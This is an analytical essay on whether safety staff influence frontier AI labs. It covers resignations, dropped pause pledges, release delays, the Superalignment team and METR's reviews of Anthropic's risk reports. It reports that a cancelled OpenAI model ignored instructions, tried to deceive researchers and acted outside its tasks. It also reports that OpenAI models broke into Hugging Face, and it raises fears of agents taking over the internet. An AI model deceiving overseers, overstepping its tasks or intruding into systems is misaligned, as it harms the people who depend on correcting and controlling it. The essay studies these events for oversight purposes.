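Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees who signed in July, resigned about six weeks later. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates his announcement to Monday, September 7, though other accounts put it a day or two later. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were stuck in a race because they trusted no one else to win.

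Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up the shares made his warning more believable, because someone who only wanted attention could have waited until November, kept the shares and published the same post. He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in the industry, but he had also criticised that company.

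His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people can be wrong about the danger. He had seen only four months of Anthropic's work, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he worried that it would. His resignation is therefore more a warning about the pressures on Anthropic than evidence of something it had done.

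While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, two team leads who stayed at the company publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more concerned they tend to be.

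This counts against the strongest form of Elmore's claim that a job at a lab makes people keep quiet. But they took less of a risk than they would have at most companies, because Anthropic often warns about extinction too. Its leaked draft prospectus included a warning to potential investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hubinger's remark about the missing plan was probably less welcome to the company. Neither he nor Marks stopped working on the technology, so a critic could still say that Anthropic had kept their labour and gained a reputation for openness.

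### The chief executives' calls for a slowdown

By September 12, within days of Coxon's announcement, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments.
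2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal.

Coxon's resignation may not have caused all this, since Amodei gave two other reasons. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group of AI agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman had said in July that the industry might have to slow down. In a blog post that Axios reported on September 9, OpenAI's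 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

So Coxon did not give the executives the idea. He may have affected when they spoke and how many people listened, since his post had more than 115 million views. Amodei's promise to bring in evaluators probably took more than a few days to arrange, which suggests Anthropic was already discussing it. The executives may also have had commercial motives. Karpf pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race, and a leader has less to fear from a slowdown that applies to everyone. Amodei's call linked to the letter and used its phrase about pacing the frontier. But he had signed that letter, so we cannot tell from the wording whether the staff influenced him or he influenced them.

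The clearest sign of Coxon's influence is the Senate's negotiations over an AI safety bill, which sources attributed largely to his resignation. The sources may have been guessing at other people's motives, but they had less reason than Coxon's supporters to exaggerate his importance.

### The government's response and Amodei's November proposals

By December the US government had done only a little of what the staff asked for in July. On September 29 the White House announced an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, but it is one page long, and President Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu treats it as industry self-regulation, adopted in response to the summer's safety failures. Amodei called it only "a start". The administration also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents,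 which is closer to the international effort the staff wanted but cannot slow AI development.

On November 30 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to control the pace of the whole frontier. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This is one of the most concrete changes at any lab that year, because outsiders can check that the evaluators exist and ask them what they have seen. But Amodei still thought that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, so his position remained far from that of Soares and of any employee who wanted the labs to stop.

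In the same essay, Amodei described a quieter way for employees to influence labs. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If so, *d*, the cost of losing staff, would also influence companies that had never employed these people. His claim is plausible because labs compete fiercely for researchers, but he has an obvious interest in believing it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz worried that candidates might name a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want. He also thought that even the best practices at any lab were badly inadequate, so copying them would not be enough.

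Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill. Stanton (2026) says in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may resist it.

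## Safety teams and safety commitments inside AI labs

Most safety-minded staff try to influence their employers through their ordinary work. They test models, write safety rules and persuade product teams to follow them. Outsiders hear about few of these efforts, but some led to announcements with known dates, and others became public when people resigned or executives talked to journalists.

### How responsible-AI staff sold their work

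Technology companies hired people to make their products fairer and less intrusive well before most of the public had heard of frontier labs. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed such staff for *Owning Ethics* and called them ethics owners. They found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that the most talented engineers should decide, that technology can solve social problems, and that a company can do only what the market allows. Someone working within these beliefs will find it easier to win support for a checklist or software tool than for cancelling a product.

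Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* and found that companies often dealt with ethical problems only in response to outside pressure. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe how companies' practice had become disconnected from their policies. Ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and their results were hard to express in the metrics used to reward their colleagues. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on, which made raising a problem personally risky.

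Having to argue for safety in business terms can lead to a mild form of absorption. Suppose an employee has ten concerns, only four of which have a business case, such as avoiding a lawsuit. She will probably win more often if she raises only those four, and after a few years she may stop looking for concerns like the other six. These studies rely on interviews, mostly about harms such as bias and privacy violations, so they show that the pressure exists but not how often people give in to it. Staff at frontier labs who worry about catastrophes may have more sympathetic chief executives, but they also face launch deadlines.

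### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a version less than a tenth of the full size, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news or spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's caution in delaying the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 was real, but the decision is weak evidence that insiders can change an institution. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who helped write the announcement, all worried about the misuse of AI, but they were helping to set the company's policy. There is no sign that they had to overcome a plan to release everything at once. OpenAI also gave up little revenue by waiting, because it was not yet selling access to its models. The decision probably delayed public access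 to a model of that size by less than nine months, since two researchers from Brown University published their own version that August.

OpenAI did not slow down its training. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei argued after GPT-2 that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have enough of a lead to make them safe. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an online service that it controlled and could charge for. By then, keeping a model on its own servers helped it prevent misuse and make money, so its later restrictions on access are weaker evidence that it was willing to make sacrifices.

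### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 to start Anthropic. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that he had realised over many years, rather than at a single turning point, that they wanted to operate differently and work with people they trusted. In Hirschman's terms this was exit, but they took their skills to a new competitor, which put more pressure on OpenAI than a quiet resignation would have.

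People disagree about whether that pressure made AI safer. Like Karnofsky, Amodei argues that rivals will copy a responsible company's safety measures, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) points to the safety frameworks that other labs published after Anthropic's own, and to the filters some companies later added that are meant to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the EU now require safety frameworks.

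Critics reply that Anthropic gave the industry another well-funded competitor. In 2022 it held back the first version of Claude and used it for safety research, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, so this delayed the race by months at most. Some early supporters, including investors, had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would keep up with the most capable public models without overtaking them. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic said was more capable than its competitors' models. Some employees have said that staying behind was only a strategy and that the company never promised it.

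The founders' departure must also have changed OpenAI, which lost several of its most safety-minded leaders at once. Nobody can say whether they would have restrained OpenAI if they had stayed. They had led the work on GPT-3, so they might instead have helped the company move faster.

Easily copied safety measures, such as published frameworks and filters, spread as Amodei hoped, but so did the faster pace of development. Anthropic can use his argument for staying at the frontier to justify, on safety grounds, almost anything that makes its models more capable.

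### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

This was less than it sounded, because the company was growing quickly. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the promise and 300 a year later, the team's 20 units would have shrunk to under 7% of the total. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), citing about half a dozen people, reported that the team never received even that amount and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

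Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

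The team published research on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones and helped fund outside researchers. But OpenAI got credit for its promise in July 2023, long before anyone could check whether the company had kept it. The companies that Westphal and Zajac studied similarly gained from announcing pay plans they did not carry out. The team may also have lost its best protector in November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman and then lost his own board seat. Leike does not seem to have been absorbed, because he moved to Anthropic and continued the same kind of research.

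### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Two smaller OpenAI teams ended with less conflict. One was AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that can do most human work. When Brundage left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. He wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. OpenAI moved his team's members to other groups and said he could have a wider impact from outside.

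In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team of about seven people. The team's job was to help staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit everyone. OpenAI called the change routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company, and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist.

That explanation may be true, and moving specialists into product teams can help if the managers there become responsible for safety. But Ali and colleagues found that routine reorganisations weakened ethics staff whether or not anyone intended this. When a company dissolves a team, outsiders learn more by asking whether its members kept their computing power and their say over releases than by reading the announcement.

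### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. The stricter ASL-3 safeguards would apply to a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make a biological weapon. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer).

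Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave safety staff real influence. Making a model hard to trick into helping with weapons requires work from many departments, including those that run the servers, handle complaints and decide which customers get exemptions. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at Anthropic, thinks the company would not have managed this without a policy of this kind. Researchers gave priority to filters that block dangerous requests because the policy required them, and an executive responsible for the policy could bring the departments together. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it was not sure that its models had reached the threshold that required them. The filters sometimes blocked harmless requests, which annoyed customers. Karnofsky is an insider with a stake in the policy's reputation, but he also doubts whether this was the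 best use of so much effort.

Over the same period, Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy. Critics complain, for example, that the company dropped a promise to define the safeguards for each level before training models at the level below.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the commitment to pause. The company gave three reasons. First, it had found its thresholds ambiguous, because quick tests could no longer show that a model's biological risks were low, and longer studies did not clearly show that they were high. Second, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, Anthropic might be unable to meet the requirements for the higher safety levels on its own, since they could include protecting its models from the most capable government hackers.

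GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes two further arguments. If Anthropic slowed down and others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to a very expensive pause.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models. It also lists the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain how its risks compare with those of competitors and what it did to alert the public.

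### Who argued for dropping the pledge

Karnofsky was a leading advocate of the change. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, but Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He expected Anthropic's models to need the next level of safeguards soon, perhaps within two years, and saw no way to have those safeguards ready in time without something close to a pause, possibly one lasting years. He did not think Anthropic should pause alone.

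This could be a case of absorption. Someone who had worried about AI for years joined a company and then helped remove its most demanding safety promise. His reasoning also resembles that of the party officials Michels described, who sincerely believed their cause depended on their organisation's survival.

Karnofsky says he never expected these policies to produce a voluntary pause and wanted them to prepare the way for regulation. METR's original proposal did let a company continue if its competitors were racing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. But Karnofsky had also described such commitments as promises to delay development if necessary. His position therefore seems to have changed less than critics suggest, though the change goes beyond correcting details.

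The critics' best argument is that people relied on the pledge. One critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and others said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples. Even so, a company that can rewrite a promise when it becomes hard to keep has not given up much by making it. Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone could be right in some circumstances, but he has described these only in a private document, so outsiders cannot hold the company to them.

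Anthropic has also limited what regulators can hold it to. It meets legal requirements partly through a separate "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complains that the framework contains no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defends both the framework and the revised policy as necessary for flexibility.

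Anthropic still slowed some training after the incidents of summer 2026, even though it had removed the pledge, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. But its leaders were free to make or reverse the decision to slow training.

### Framework changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI had already written into its own framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

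Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision went in the other direction. It extended the framework to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and gave more attention to models that might resist human control. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the framework describes illustrative safeguards for high-stakes uses inside the company. These safeguards address a danger that release rules miss, because labs use their best models themselves before anyone else can. But they are only examples, so Google could widen its framework without committing itself to much.

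Little is publicly known about who argued for either change, so neither is good evidence on whether insiders can reform a lab. Together with Anthropic's revision, the two changes suggest that staff can get a framework to cover a new danger more easily than they can preserve a promise to stop.

### The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

One of the best-documented cases of safety staff delaying a release took place in February 2025. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that senior members of Anthropic's safety team messaged Amodei mid-month, fearing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, could help someone make a biological weapon.

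Anthropic's frontier red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in new models, was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, working from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. The team offered to go without sleep and finish testing within 72 hours so that the release could stay on schedule. Amodei told them that they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late.

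The dates fit this account. Anthropic released the model on February 24, so the delay can't have lasted much more than a week. In its technical report on the model, Anthropic also described tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, and warned that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards. But the story of how the decision was made comes mainly from Amodei and his staff, who had good reason to tell it.

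On the four-part test, the staff raised a concern in time, and their concern changed the release date. But they were not really opposing their chief executive, since he gave them more time than they asked for. The safety framework also required an assessment, so other people in their jobs might have raised the same concern. The episode is better evidence that Anthropic's staff could get their concerns heard than that they could overrule anyone.

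Amodei called the delay "painful". Anthropic was raising billions of dollars, and its annualized revenue doubled from about $1 billion to $2 billion in the four months to April, or from roughly $20 million to $40 million a week. But customers could keep paying for older models during the delay, so Anthropic probably lost only a small part of that revenue. The case doesn't show what the company would have done if the tests had gone badly and the delay had stretched to months.

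A release at OpenAI the year before went differently. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) report in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* that employees felt pressed to fit tests of the GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. Some complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The staff completed their tests, but the tests seem to have had little chance of delaying the launch.

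The time available for testing may be shrinking more generally. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, while outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 internally for longer than that.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave up more with Claude Mythos Preview. It began using an early version internally on February 24, 2026, the day it dropped its pledge to pause. On April 7 it announced the model but gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It said it did not plan a general release, because Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

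Restricting Mythos probably cost Anthropic far more than delaying Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the company could have sold the model widely. Amodei later listed the restriction among the safety decisions that had cost Anthropic most, alongside its strict biological filters. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of them. A wide release of Mythos, for example, could have led to a wave of attacks on customers' computers, which would also have hurt Anthropic's business.

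The safety staff's contribution is hard to judge. Someone had to test the model and recognise the danger, and a lab with weaker testing might have found the flaws only after release. But no public record shows that executives had planned a general release and that staff talked them out of it. The case is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue, but weaker evidence that its insiders made it do so.

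The restriction also applied only to outsiders, and Anthropic went on using the model itself. A lab that keeps a dangerous model off the market can still use it to build the next one. Internal models can also have access to valuable code and training systems with little outside scrutiny.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's staff also write formal assessments of how dangerous its models are, and outsiders have begun to check them. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting against people in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Karnofsky co-wrote the report, which Anthropic published with reviews by two other employees and by METR.

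METR was more critical of the next report, from February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August 2026 report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or to training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker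 than it looked.

The reason the risk is low matters for judging what safety staff have achieved. As a rough illustration,

risk = *c* × *u*,

where *c* is the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and *u* is the chance that such a model would try to and get past the safeguards. If *c* is 1% and *u* is 10%, the risk is 0.1%. If the next models raise *c* to 50% and the safety work has not improved, the risk becomes 5%. A lab can therefore have a good safety record for years without its safety team having solved the problem.

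This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored their review, but it made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

On October 15 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in which six METR staff would get company computers, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

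The first results came out in November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Karnofsky had hoped that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid about thresholds once crossing one no longer meant a pause. This one disagreement does not prove him wrong, because the evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated research since the previous report, so outsiders have to check which version a model is supposed to have crossed.

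METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a good reason to keep research secret. But the redactions also make the findings hard for the public to check, so people have to rely on METR's judgement. METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions had been made and how much its findings depended on the redacted material.

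## Observable signs of influence and of absorption

METR's evaluators could read Anthropic's internal evidence, but most people who judge a lab cannot. A job candidate, journalist or legislator has to rely on release dates, published policies, job changes and former employees' accounts. None of these proves that safety-minded staff influence decisions, but some are more likely to appear at a lab where they have influence.

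### Signs of influence

| Sign | What to look for | Where to look | Evidence for it | What could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A costly decision follows a recorded objection | A delay, cancellation or lost contract, with a dated objection before it | Memos, court records, former staff | Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet after safety staff raised a concern | Executives had already decided, or a technical fault caused the delay |
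| Power to stop a release, and its use | A named person or body that can refuse, and a release that it stopped | Safety frameworks, launch announcements | Thiokol's engineers could advise against the Challenger launch but not prevent it | Leaders can overrule the refusal, or allow it only when little money is at stake |
| Promised resources arrive | Staff and computing power received, compared with the promise | Former staff, press reports, outside evaluators | Many companies announced pay plans and share buybacks that they did not carry out | The company relabels ordinary product work as safety work |
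| The safety head has high rank | A direct line to the board, and pay close to that of other top executives | Organisation charts, securities filings | Ellul and Yerramilli found lower tail risk at banks with stronger risk functions | A powerful safety head who wants more risk |
| A commitment holds the first time it binds | The company does the expensive thing it promised | The framework, compared with what the company did | Google gave up its weapons pledge once refusing military work became costly | An accident would have forced the same step |
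| Dissenters win promotion | Known critics gain staff or authority | Job announcements, professional profiles | Gunnery officers rose in the US Navy after Sims's reform | A grand title with no staff, or promotion only for mild critics |
| Outsiders verify the company's claims | Evaluators with good access who can publish without permission | The evaluators' own reports | METR thought Anthropic might have crossed a threshold for automated research | The company chooses what evaluators see, or redacts what they found |

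OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows that the power to stop a release is hard to interpret. The company had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It had released three other GPT-6 models in September, so customers still had something new to buy, but cancelling a major improvement was probably expensive.

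The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop a release, but not that safety staff could have stopped this one against the executives' wishes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group. The Index also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

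OpenAI's pause the month before is a better test of whether a commitment holds. The company's framework has a "Critical" level for dangerous hacking ability. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached this level, and it paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks. So the framework seems to have held. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites the break-in at Hugging Face, which might have forced even a company without a framework to pause.

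Some evidence from banking supports treating the pay of people responsible for risk or safety as a sign of their influence. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study of mortgage lenders, which found that lenders that gave the risk manager a larger share of the pay of the five best-paid executives had fewer loan defaults. Outsiders can seldom check pay at a lab, but once Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, its filings may show whether anyone responsible for safety is among its best-paid executives.

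The resources companies devote to safety are also hard to check. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on safety, OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but gave no numbers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the share of staff working on safety is rising or falling.

Outside verification matters because a company can publish a lot and still leave out the most important part. Amodei admitted in September that, in Anthropic's long risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside testers are not always independent, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of theirs. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

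### Signs of absorption

| Sign | What to look for | Where to look | Evidence for it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company rewrites a commitment as it is about to bind | A requirement that disappears shortly before a model would trigger it | Old and new versions of the framework | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when a leading advocate of the change expected it to apply soon | The correction of a badly chosen threshold |
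| The company dissolves a safety team or moves it into product or communications | Members who lose computing power or their say over releases | Professional profiles, former staff | Reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on | A move that makes product managers responsible for safety |
| The company cites safety staff when lobbying against rules | Claims that a law is unnecessary because the company employs such people | Testimony, letters to legislators | The White House used officials who doubted the Vietnam War to soothe its critics | Staff who sincerely think the rule is a bad one |
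| An insider's views drift towards the company's | A changed opinion with no new evidence or argument behind it | Dated essays, talks and posts | James Thomson noticed how government had changed his thinking only after he left | Persuasion by a good argument |
| An insider keeps postponing objections | The same concern waiting for a better moment, again and again | The insider's notes, friends | Officials kept quiet about Vietnam to save their influence for later | A later decision that really does matter more |

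The first two signs concern the company and can appear even if no employee has changed their mind. They show that staff failed to protect something, perhaps after a hard fight. The last two concern an individual. A lab's staff can keep all their convictions and never win, so anyone judging a case should decide whether they are asking about the company or the person.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a suspicious change to its safety framework. The draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and that the final framework, published in August, left them out. Outsiders can't show that the model's results caused the change. But companies often revise their frameworks without explaining why, so outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a retreat.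 A revision is more reassuring if the company lists every change and gives its reasons well before the old rule would have applied.

The *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. This suggests that voluntary promises are unreliable, but it is little help in judging whether staff have more influence at some of these companies than at others. All four face the same competition, which may have outweighed even strong staff influence.

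### How to weigh a sign

A sign is useful to the extent that it appears more often where staff have influence than where they do not. One can put this as

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if staff have influence) / (chance of the sign if they do not).

Suppose someone thinks a lab's safety staff are as likely to have influence as to lack it, so the odds are 1 to 1. The lab then delays a release. If 40% of labs with influential safety staff would delay a release in a given year, but only 20% of other labs would, the delay raises the odds that the staff have influence to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. A second, independent sign that is also twice as likely at labs with influential staff raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%.

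Similarly, signs of absorption lower the odds that staff have influence. If the lab then dissolves its safety team, and this is half as likely where staff have influence as where they don't, the odds fall back to 2 to 1.

These steps work only if the signs are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely for reasons unrelated to staff influence. Suppose the lab delayed the release because its model had broken into another company, and announced a new safety post the same week. Almost any lab would do both after such an embarrassment. Once the delay is known, the new post might be 90% likely if staff have influence and 75% likely if they do not. The post is only 1.2 times as likely if they have influence, so the odds that they do rise from 2:1 to 2.4:1, or 71%. Treating the post as independent of the delay would have given 80%.

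News reports can lead to the same error. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the finding about weakened promises, but its source is the *AI Safety Index*, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how much double counting can matter. The estimate again starts from even odds that the team could change important decisions at OpenAI, and the ratios are rough guesses.

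The promise of 20% of the company's computing power is weak evidence that the team had influence. If a company that would listen to the team was 1.3 times as likely to make that promise as one that wouldn't, even odds become 1.3 to 1, or 57%. The report that the team never received the computing power is much stronger evidence against influence. If that failure was only a quarter as likely where the team had influence, the odds fall to about 0.33 to 1, or 25%.

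The team's leaders then left and OpenAI dissolved it. These events add little new evidence because they mostly followed from the struggle for computing power, which the reader has already counted. Jan Leike resigned partly because of that struggle, and a team that has lost both its leaders is easy to dissolve. If the departures and the dissolution together were 0.8 times as likely where the team had influence as where it had none, the chance that it had influence is about 21%. Counting them as two separate signs, each half as likely where the team had influence, would lower that chance to about 8%.

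The team began with a strong reporting line because one of its leaders was a co-founder with a seat on the board, but he lost the seat within months. No outside evaluator could check how much computing power the team received. There is little sign that its leaders' views drifted, so the team seems to have lost rather than been absorbed by the company.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic is harder to judge because the signs conflict. In February it removed its promise to pause, and in April it kept Claude Mythos Preview off the general market. In the autumn it gave METR's staff unusual access. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

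The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment before it went ahead. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

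One reader asked whether the company had just finished a round of training and would have spent those weeks refining its new models anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. Someone might, but a company that is merely between training runs has not clearly broken any rule. A third pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic's six-week pause reduced its lead by less than six weeks.

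Other steps may be easier to check. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which anyone can watch for. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable (InfoQ, *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎*, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The embedded evaluators could report whether Anthropic really waits, and whether training resumes in January because the safeguards are ready or just because the six weeks are over.

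Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill suggested the opposite. In October safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state rules. Anthropic promised the revision after criticism from outside, so the promise is not evidence that employees had objected successfully.

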